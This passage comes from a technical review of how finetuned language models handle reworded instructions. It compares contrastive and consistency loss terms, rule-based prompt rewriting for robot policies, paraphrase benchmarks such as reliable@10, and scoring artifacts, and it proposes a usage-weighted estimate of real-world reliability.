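which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. Suppose "Write a line ending in 'rain'" makes the model put 'rain' last with probability 0.9, and "Finish the line with 'rain'" does so with probability 0.3. Treating every other word as a single alternative, the divergence is about 0.21. Two equally wrong responses would have a divergence of zero, so the method needs the other two terms to keep the model accurate. Sadrieh and Štefánik set all three weights to 1.

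CoIN works on the model's internal representations instead. As *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (2024) explains, the aim is to give two wordings of the same instruction similar representations. The method uses groups of four instructions with their responses. For the poetry model, a group could include:

- an anchor, "Write a line ending in 'rain'";
- a positive, "Finish the line with 'rain'", which has the same content in new wording;
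- a negative, "Write a line ending in 'stone'", which has the same template with a different argument.

The fourth member is another negative. If s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the anchor's representation and the positive's, and s₁ and s₂ are its similarities to the two negatives, the usual contrastive loss is

L(contrast) = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ))]

The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. With τ at 0.05, as in these experiments, a similarity of 0.9 to the positive and 0.8 to both negatives gives a loss of about 0.24. The loss falls as the model moves the positive closer and the negatives further away, so minimising it should make the representation depend less on the template and more on the argument. Training adds this term to the ordinary loss with a weight λ, and Sadrieh describes a cap that keeps the added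 term from exceeding the ordinary loss.

Neither CoIN nor PPCL reliably did better than training on several templates without an extra loss term. CoIN had the highest average on Qwen3-8B, but led all-shuffled batches by only 0.673 to 0.668. PPCL was best on Llama3.1-8B by rank accuracy, though not by Rouge-L on the worst template. On the two small models, both methods scored lower on the worst template than training with one template per batch.

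Sadrieh and Štefánik tested whether the extra terms had their intended effect by measuring how much more similar two wordings of one example were than two different examples. CoIN had the intended effect at the last token of the *response*, where training applied it. The difference there was 0.74 to 0.79 with CoIN and at most 0.063 with any other method. At the last token of the *prompt*, CoIN's lead was about 0.03 or less on the Qwen models, and it did worse than the best of the simple methods on the Llama models.

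A model has to generate its response from the prompt, so similarity that appears only after the correct response does little to help. The anchor and its positive also share a response, so the model may have reduced the loss partly by recognising that response instead of relating the two instructions.

PPCL failed in a different way. It made the Llama models more consistent across wordings than any other method did on new examples from the training tasks, in the training templates, but this advantage disappeared on the test tasks. For Llama3.2-1B, the divergence on the training tasks was 0.109 after single-template training and 0.024 with PPCL. On the test tasks, it was 0.070 after single-template training and 0.088 with PPCL. The model had learnt to respond alike only to particular sets of templates. Ordinary training on several templates had already reduced the divergence on the training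 tasks to about 0.03, so PPCL's extra term could reduce it only slightly further.

The comparison does not rule out extra loss terms in general, because it covers only one method of each kind, mostly on tasks with short answers, and the researchers used CoIN's recommended weight and temperature without tuning them.

### Changing what the model receives

Adding worked examples to the prompt is the simplest method that leaves the finetuned model unchanged. It reduced the variation between templates in all of FLAN's task clusters, and on one small test set the standard deviation fell from 14.7 points to 4.4. Sadrieh and Štefánik gave their untuned models four examples per prompt, taken from the test tasks themselves, but only Qwen3-8B did better on average this way than after single-template finetuning. The examples also make every request longer and so more expensive, whereas a developer pays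 for finetuning once.

Watts and Cui rewrite the request instead. They first collected about 5,450 phrasings of robot tasks and scored each one. For tasks they could simulate, they had π0 make 36 attempts per phrasing. For the others, they compared the policy's predicted gripper movements with an expert's, a measure that correlated only moderately with success (0.54).

A language model then condensed the scores into 10 to 20 rules, such as using 'plate' instead of 'dish' and 'on' instead of 'onto'. When a request arrives, a second model rewrites it once according to the rules, and the unchanged policy carries out the rewritten request.

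On twelve tasks not used to develop the rules, rewriting raised π0's success rate by 16% to 27% in relative terms, depending on the kind of request and the model that did the rewriting. Without rewriting, π0 succeeded in only 23% to 26% of attempts, so the absolute gains were about 4 to 6.5 percentage points, and the robot still failed roughly 70% of the time.

Some of the gain comes from rewriting itself. When Claude rewrote people's own requests using the rules, success was 21.7% higher than with no rewriting and 11.2% higher than when it rewrote them without the rules. The rules helped most with deliberately convoluted requests, where rewriting without them hardly helped.

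For π0.5, the rules raised success from 93.6% to 97.8% on tasks in its finetuning data and made no difference on other tasks. Replacing 'hot plate' and similar terms with 'stove' could account for almost all of this gain. That change raised success by 45 points on about nine of the 100 phrases, which amounts to about 4 of the 4.2 points gained on average.

Rewriting has several drawbacks. The rules fit one policy, so a developer would have to collect new scores for another policy. The two model calls before the robot moves take about 4 seconds with a small local model and up to 20 seconds with Gemini. Rewriting can also make a request worse if its wording was already familiar. Rewriting without the rules lowered success on the benchmark's standard instructions from 36.1% to 30.5%, although this comparison involved only twelve instructions.

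A more serious risk is that the rewriter could change what the user meant. If the user says "dish" but means a bowl, the rule about plates turns an ambiguous request into a clear but wrong one. Watts and Cui do not report checking whether the rewrites kept the user's meaning. Their success rates are a partial check, because a rewrite that changed the task would usually fail. But in their tests the user always wanted one of the benchmark's tasks, so a rewriter that turned unusual requests into common ones would still score well, even though it would work badly for users who wanted something unusual.

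A rewriter for text instructions would also have to leave the arguments unchanged, since the rule about plates would ruin "Write a sentence ending in 'dish'". A developer could reduce this risk by asking users to confirm the new wording. Displaying templates, as CoPoet did, also steers users towards familiar wording but lets them choose the words themselves.

### Which instructions each method has helped with

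The methods help with different cells of the table of seen and unseen templates and arguments.

| Method | Where it helped | Template | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider argument ranges | Numbers that a narrower range would have left out | Seen | Unseen without the wider range |
| PPCL | Consistency across trained wordings, in the Llama models | Seen | Unseen |
| PAFT | New wordings of familiar tasks | Unseen | Unseen |
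| Several templates per dataset | New tasks, mainly in small models | Unseen | Unseen |
| More datasets and tasks | New tasks | Unseen | Unseen |
| Reinforcement learning on varied constraints | New constraints, some close to the trained ones | Unseen | Mostly unseen |
| Damaged instructions | Damaged test instructions, usually by under a point | Unseen | Unseen |
| Rewriting rules, π0.5 | New wordings of tasks in the finetuning data | Unseen | Mostly seen |
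| Rewriting rules, π0 | Mainly tasks with unfamiliar objects | Unseen | Unseen |

CoIN has no row because its gains were no more dependable than those of training on several templates, which it also requires.

Most of the rows have both an unseen template and an unseen argument because text benchmarks normally use new questions at test time, whether or not the wording is also new. PAFT's gain therefore probably comes from better handling of new wordings, but isolating that effect would require testing the training questions in new templates. None of these experiments separately tested new combinations of seen templates and seen arguments either, although a developer could easily do so by holding back some pairings from the training data.

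## Whether in-domain success overstates reliability in use

How much any of these methods would help users depends on how often they send each kind of instruction. Developers need the same information to interpret a success rate measured on familiar instructions. Such a rate may overstate how reliable a model is in use, and the argument that it does has four premises:

1. The test instructions resemble the finetuning data.
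2. Users' requests differ from the finetuning data.
3. The model succeeds less often on requests that differ.
4. The score means the same thing for test instructions as for users' requests.

Suppose we sort users' requests into the four cells formed by seen and unseen templates and arguments. If w_c is the share of requests in cell c and s_c is the success rate there, the success rate in use is

R = Σ w_c·s_c

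and the in-domain success rate, s_in, overstates it by

s_in − R = Σ w_c·(s_in − s_c)

In-domain success greatly overstates reliability only if many requests fall in cells where success is much lower. For example, if one request in ten is unfamiliar and success on those requests is 30 points lower, R is only 3 points below the in-domain rate.

CoPoet's results show that much also depends on the score. Suppose all its users kept to trained templates and half their requests had unseen arguments.

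| Score | Seen arguments | Unseen arguments | R, half of each | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 73.2% | 35.8% | 54.5% | 18.7 points |
| Human raters | 86.2% | 92.5% | 89.4% | −3.2 points |

In-domain success overstates reliability by almost 19 points on the automatic score but slightly understates it on the human ratings. The raters judged the best of five outputs, so their ratings are not simply corrections of the automatic score. Still, if the choice of score can change even the direction of the error, each premise needs its own evidence.

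### Benchmark wording

CoPoet built its easiest test set from the training templates and arguments, so the set was known to be in-domain. Outsiders who test a commercial model on a public benchmark can rarely check whether the benchmark is in-domain for that model. They can look for indirect evidence by paraphrasing the benchmark, since a model that trained on the original wording should do better with it than with the paraphrases.

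*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models perform with a benchmark's original templates and with paraphrases of them. The researchers used GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase the templates of 25 benchmark tasks and removed faulty paraphrases by hand, which left roughly 200 per task. Ten of the tasks came from LMENTRY, a set of simple language exercises such as writing a word without a given letter. On these ten tasks, 16 instruction-tuned models did better with the original wording than with the average paraphrase in only 89 of 160 model-task pairs (56%).

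Some models did benefit from the original wording. Alpaca-13B scored more than one standard deviation above its average in seven of the ten tasks. Four older OpenAI models did better with the original wording in 72.5% of cases, and one of them, davinci, gained 21 points on average. But the largest Flan-T5 scored almost four standard deviations below its average on one task. For most of these models, a score from the benchmark's own wording could be far from the model's average without being consistently too high. Where it was too high, the original instructions may have been clearer than those GPT-3.5 wrote, rather than more familiar to the model.

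### What users ask for

In CoPoet's user study, people chose their own instructions, and about 18% of these combined two requirements in a way not seen in training. The rest used trained templates, with an unknown mix of seen and unseen arguments. If we apply the human ratings to these shares, R is 0.18 × 77.6 + 0.82 × 86.2 = 84.7% if all the arguments in the trained templates were seen, and 89.8% if none were. The in-domain rate of 86.2% is within that range, so it was a fair guide for this system by this score.

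The study also found a difference in task mix that the four cells don't capture. Requests to continue a poem made up at most 5.5% of the training pairs but 36.8% of users' instructions, and they all used a familiar template. A cell's success rate depends on which instructions it contains, so a test has to match actual use in its mix of tasks as well as its share of unseen instructions.

The weights for general chatbots are harder to estimate. Even IFBench is little help, because its prompts come from real conversations but its researchers added the constraints. In open chat, users choose both the template and the argument, so most requests could well fall outside the seen cells.

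In many applications, however, users never write the template. *From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) collected 2,163 templates from the code of open-source applications built on language models. One of them tells the model to recommend songs that are perfect for whatever the user types, such as "light music for bedtime". If the developer has finetuned a model on that template, both unseen-template cells have a weight of zero, and only unseen arguments can lower R. If the developer uses a general model instead, the template may be new to it, but the template is the same for every user and the developer can test it before release.

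A fixed template doesn't guarantee simple arguments, though. A user of the music application could type "three sad songs, oldest first, nothing by a band", which adds its own requirements. Mao and colleagues analysed the developers' code, not users' messages, so their data do not show how often this happens.

### Whether unfamiliar requests fail more often

The evidence that success falls on unfamiliar requests is mixed. Unseen wordings, for instance, usually cost the models that Sun and colleagues tested only a few points. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, report what look like much larger drops. They took the 541 prompts in IFEval and had a language model write nine "cousin prompts" for each, three of each kind:

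- *Rephrasing* changes the wording and nothing else.
- *Reconfiguration* changes a value or the setting, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".
- *Distractor addition* adds a compatible requirement, such as plain-text paragraphs, which the scoring then ignores.

These correspond roughly to paraphrased templates, new arguments and compositional instructions, although outsiders can't know which prompts a commercial model has trained on. The main measure, reliable@10, is the share of groups in which the model satisfies the original prompt and all nine cousins. The table shows the most and least reliable of the 46 models.

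| Prompts the model must satisfy | GPT-5 | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 95.9% | 58.0% |
| The original and three rephrasings | 90.4% | 41.4% |
| The original and three reconfigurations | 88.7% | 34.2% |
| The original and three with distractors | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| All ten | 78.4% | 22.2% |

GPT-5's fall from 95.9% to 78.4% could be due entirely to stricter scoring, because the first figure requires one success and the second requires ten. If GPT-5 had also satisfied 95.9% of the cousin prompts, with independent failures, its reliable@10 would have been 0.959¹⁰, or 66%, which is lower than the score it got. GPT-5 could even have done slightly better on the cousins than on the originals. It failed at least one prompt in 21.6% of the groups, and if it failed only one in each of those, its failure rate on the cousins was about 2%, compared with 4.1% on the originals.

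The table does limit how large the average drop could be. GPT-5 satisfied all three rephrasings in at least 90.4% of groups, so its average success on rephrasings was at most 5.5 points below its success on the originals. The limits for reconfigurations and distractors are 7.2 and 9.4 points. For Qwen3-0.6B, the limits are 17 to 25 points, so a large drop remains possible for a small model.

Some of the failures may not be due to unfamiliarity. In a pilot experiment, Dong and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for responses of various lengths and found that changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many responses fail. The new limit is easier, since any response within 600 words is also within 610. A more likely explanation is that any small change to an instruction makes the model write a different response, which has its own chance of failing. The models picked the most likely token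 at each step, so repeating a prompt normally gives the same response, and the researchers did not measure how often another response to the same prompt would fail. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates variation between wordings from variation between runs, and notes that combining the two gives only an upper limit on the effect of wording.

If unfamiliarity were a major cause of failure, a prompt's familiarity should help predict whether the model will follow it. Dong and colleagues tested this on two Qwen models using *perplexity*, which is higher for text to which the model assigns lower probability. For each model, they compared 600 prompts it had followed with 600 it had not. They measured prediction by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen followed prompt gets a better score than a randomly chosen unfollowed one, so 0.5 is chance. Perplexity scored 0.497 and 0.529. The prompts all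 came from one benchmark and may have differed too little in familiarity for this to be a strong test. The models' own stated confidence was hardly more useful, at 0.549 and 0.518, so users cannot rely on it to warn them of a likely failure.

### Users who try again

A user who gets a bad response can ask again. If attempts succeed independently and the user recognises a good response, the success rate after up to r attempts is

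R(r) = Σ w_c·[1 − (1 − s_c)ʳ]

If half the requests are unfamiliar, CoPoet's automatic scores imply a 75.8% chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds, which is higher than the 73.2% in-domain success rate for a single output. The real two-attempt figure would be lower, as with CoPoet's best-of-five selection, because failures tend to recur on the same instructions.

Dong and colleagues tested a similar idea by sampling several responses to each prompt and counting the prompt as a success if any passed. With three responses per prompt, the small model Qwen3-4B scored above the 71.0% reliable@10 that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the best open model, achieved with one. The gains levelled off at around 12 responses.

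Retrying only helps users who can recognise a failure. Anyone can see that a line ends in the wrong word, but a user who asks about the Cholmondeley family may not notice an invented history. Retrying also takes effort. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, writers had about 35 suggested lines to choose from for each four-line poem, and in 86% of the poems more than half of the text came from the suggestions. A system can therefore be useful even when most of its outputs are not, if users can quickly spot and replace the bad ones.

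Users may also learn which wordings work and send more requests that fall in the cells where the model does well, which changes the weights in the formula.

### When the score changes its meaning

Even if the model does equally well on two sets of instructions, a scoring program may not treat them equally. Let p be the true success rate, t the share of good responses that the program passes, and f the share of bad responses that it passes. The measured success rate is

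q = t·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose that p is 80% and f is 5% for both seen and unseen arguments. Suppose also that the program passes 95% of good responses with seen arguments but only 60% with unseen ones, perhaps because the unseen ones are long phrases that writers would naturally reword. The measured rates are then 77% and 49%, a drop of 28 points, even though the model does equally well on both.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from scoring of this kind. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. The conventional way to score multiple-choice questions is to treat the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. They compared this with letting the model write an answer and having a second language model judge whether it matched the correct one.

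On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under the conventional method ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, which is impossible with a standard deviation that small across 12 templates. A range of 1.7 points would fit.) The ranking of the four open models was also much more consistent across templates under the judge.

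A well-made program can also score answers reliably. On a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues' program recognised different ways of writing the same expression, and its results were about as stable as the judge's.

Stable averages can hide a lot of variation between individual answers. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were all correct or all wrong for 73% of the questions, while for the other 27% correctness depended on the template. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, only 52% of questions had the same result under every template. The average barely moves if as many answers improve as get worse, so a developer can see a stable benchmark score while a user who asks one question may get a wrong answer that another wording would have avoided.

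Whether a rigid score is wrong also depends on how the answer will be used. A person won't mind reading "the second option" instead of "B", but software that expects a single letter may break. *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance* (Sakai, Nohejl and colleagues, 2024) compared free answers with *constrained decoding*, in which a program lets the model choose only tokens that fit the expected format. On a Japanese test of everyday knowledge, constrained decoding raised the score of the instruction-tuned Llama-2-13B from 38.5% to 54.0%, but lowered that of the instruction-tuned LLM-jp-13B from 78.3% to 20.2%, about what guessing would give. LLM-jp-13B's finetuning data included some of the test's tasks, so it may have learnt to give those answers in a form that the constraint did not allow.

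Scoring can affect conclusions about finetuning even when almost every answer is readable. In a second experiment, Choi finetuned Qwen3-8B to judge whether a product was relevant to a shopping query. Each run used one of two fixed instructions. He then tested ten wordings of the instruction in two ways. In *free generation*, the model wrote its answer and a program extracted the label from the start. In *forced choice*, the program took the label to which the model gave the higher probability.

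| | Before finetuning | After, first instruction | After, second instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, free generation | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
| Sensitivity, forced choice | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |
| Accuracy with training wording / other nine, free generation | | 70.3% / 66.8% | 69.6% / 66.7% |
| Accuracy with training wording / other nine, forced choice | | 69.6% / 67.2% | 69.7% / 67.0% |

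In free generation, finetuning seemed to make the model more sensitive to wording. In forced choice, sensitivity fell with one instruction and hardly changed with the other. This difference might be due to chance. Choi gives no confidence intervals for this experiment, and the accuracies before finetuning are all multiples of 1/600, which suggests that the test used 600 products. On a test of that size, the rise in sensitivity from 0.0121 to 0.0171 in free generation is a change from about seven products to ten. Unreadable answers cannot explain the difference, since 99.8% of the freely written answers began with a valid label.

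Choi's ranking experiment did not test the training instructions, but this one did, so we can estimate directly how far in-domain success overstated success with new wordings. The estimate is 2.4 to 3.4 points, and the two scoring methods roughly agree. The second instruction already did at least a point better than the others before finetuning, so not all of its lead comes from training.

The training wording also accounts for some of the apparent rise in sensitivity. If we exclude it from the free-generation results, the spread among the other nine wordings falls from about 0.012 to 0.008 for the first instruction, but still rises to about 0.015 for the second.

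### How many templates a test needs

Test instructions are a sample of what users might ask, and the sampling error depends on both their templates and their arguments. Suppose a tester picks n_T templates and n_A arguments at random and combines every template with every argument. The variance of the average score is approximately

Var ≈ σ_T²/n_T + σ_A²/n_A + σ_TA²/(n_T·n_A)

where σ_T is the standard deviation between templates and σ_A the standard deviation between arguments. The last term covers whatever is peculiar to one combination, including the luck of a single response.

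If σ_T is 10 points and the test uses one template, the first term is 100, so the standard error is at least 10 points however many arguments the test includes. With ten templates, that term contributes √(100/10), or about 3 points. The next table adds hypothetical values of 20 points for σ_A and 40 for σ_TA. Each test contains 1,000 instructions.

| Templates | Arguments | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
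| 1 | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 10 | 6.5 points |

A tester who wants only the average can do slightly better by using each argument once, with a template picked at random. Ten templates and 1,000 arguments then give a standard error of √(100/10 + 400/1,000 + 1,600/1,000), or 3.5 points, with the same number of instructions. Mizrahi and colleagues did much the same to save money when they tested OpenAI's models.

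Combining every template with every argument has a different advantage, because it shows whether the model fails on an argument in every wording or only in some. Sakai and colleagues built their datasets this way. One of them combines 18 templates with 9,815 sentence pairs, which gives 176,670 test instructions.

The formula assumes that the templates are a random sample of the wordings that matter. Ten paraphrases by GPT-3.5 are a sample of how GPT-3.5 writes, and users may write quite differently. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the templates must also ask for the same task in the same answer format, or the variation between them will include real differences in difficulty. If a developer has fixed the template, no templates are being sampled, so the first term disappears and the right test uses one template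 with many arguments.

Adding more templates and arguments to a test doesn't reduce error from the scoring method. *Hidden Measurement Error* recommends averaging results over several scoring methods or reporting how much the results differ between them.

### Best, average and worst wordings

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that when a test includes many wordings, the right way to summarise the results depends on who will use the summary. An application developer can pick the best wording and keep it, so the relevant figure is the maximum score over templates. A company that releases a general model should report the average.

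The two can differ enormously. On LMENTRY's rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B shared first place by maximum score, with 74%, but their averages over all templates were 17% and 15%. For products that need both, the researchers propose a combined score,

maximum × [1 − (maximum − average)]

which for Falcon is 0.74 × 0.43, or 0.32. Sakai and colleagues' "Sharpe score", named after a ratio that investors use, likewise takes account of how much results vary between templates.

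When a developer picks the best-scoring of many templates, its score can easily overstate its true success rate. If 240 templates all have a true success rate of 50%, and the developer tests each on its own 100 examples, the best score will be about 64% by chance. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to test the chosen template again on new examples.

None of these summaries shows whether the same requests fail every time. Suppose two models each succeed on 90% of requests in each of ten wordings. If one always fails on the same tenth of requests, it satisfies 90% of them in all ten wordings, but if the other's failures are independent, it satisfies only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, in all ten. A measure such as reliable@10 captures this difference, which matters to a business that sends many slightly different versions of one request. Using it can also change which model looks best.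 Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among the open models on the original IFEval prompts but seventh on reliable@10.

Developers can also train for reliable@10, in which case a high score is itself an in-domain result. Dong and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on further variants of the IFEval prompts, removing only exact copies of test prompts, and the model's reliable@10 rose above 45%. Finetuning on general instructions slightly lowered it.

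### A test weighted by use

A developer who has the finetuning data and a log of users' requests could estimate R directly. The developer would first draw a few hundred requests from the log, split each into a template and its arguments, and search the finetuning data for both. The share of requests in each cell gives that cell's weight, and the sample need not be large. If 30% of 400 requests fall in an unfamiliar cell, the standard error of that share is 2.3 points. If success in that cell is 20 points lower than elsewhere, an error that large changes R by about half a point.

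Next, the developer needs instructions for all four cells. Combining ten trained templates and ten new ones from the log with 50 trained arguments and 50 new ones gives 500 instructions per cell. The trained and new arguments should be similar in length and rarity, and the developer should remove any pairing that occurred in training. If the log contains unseen compositions or entirely new requirements, these should have their own success rates and weights, separate from those for paraphrases.

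The model then answers each instruction once, with no selection among outputs, and a program scores the answers. People judge a random sample from every cell, which gives separate estimates of t and f for each. The corrected success rate is

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

In the earlier example, this turns both 77% and 49% back into 80%.

The last step is to apply the weights. Here are hypothetical results for one model in two settings, a chatbot and an application with a fixed template on which the model was finetuned:

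| Template | Argument | Success rate | Share of chatbot requests | Share of application requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Seen | 85% | 10% | 40% |
| Seen | Unseen | 80% | 15% | 60% |
| Unseen | Seen | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Unseen | Unseen | 65% | 50% | 0% |

The in-domain success rate is 85% in both settings, but reliability in use (R) is about 72% for the chatbot and 82% for the application. The in-domain rate therefore overstates reliability by about 13 points for the chatbot and 3 points for the application.

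Usage logs are also biased, because people stop asking for things that have failed before. Weighting test results by experienced users' requests would therefore make the model look more reliable than a newcomer would find it. Counting new users' first requests separately would reduce this bias. The developer would need to repeat the count as the product and its users change.
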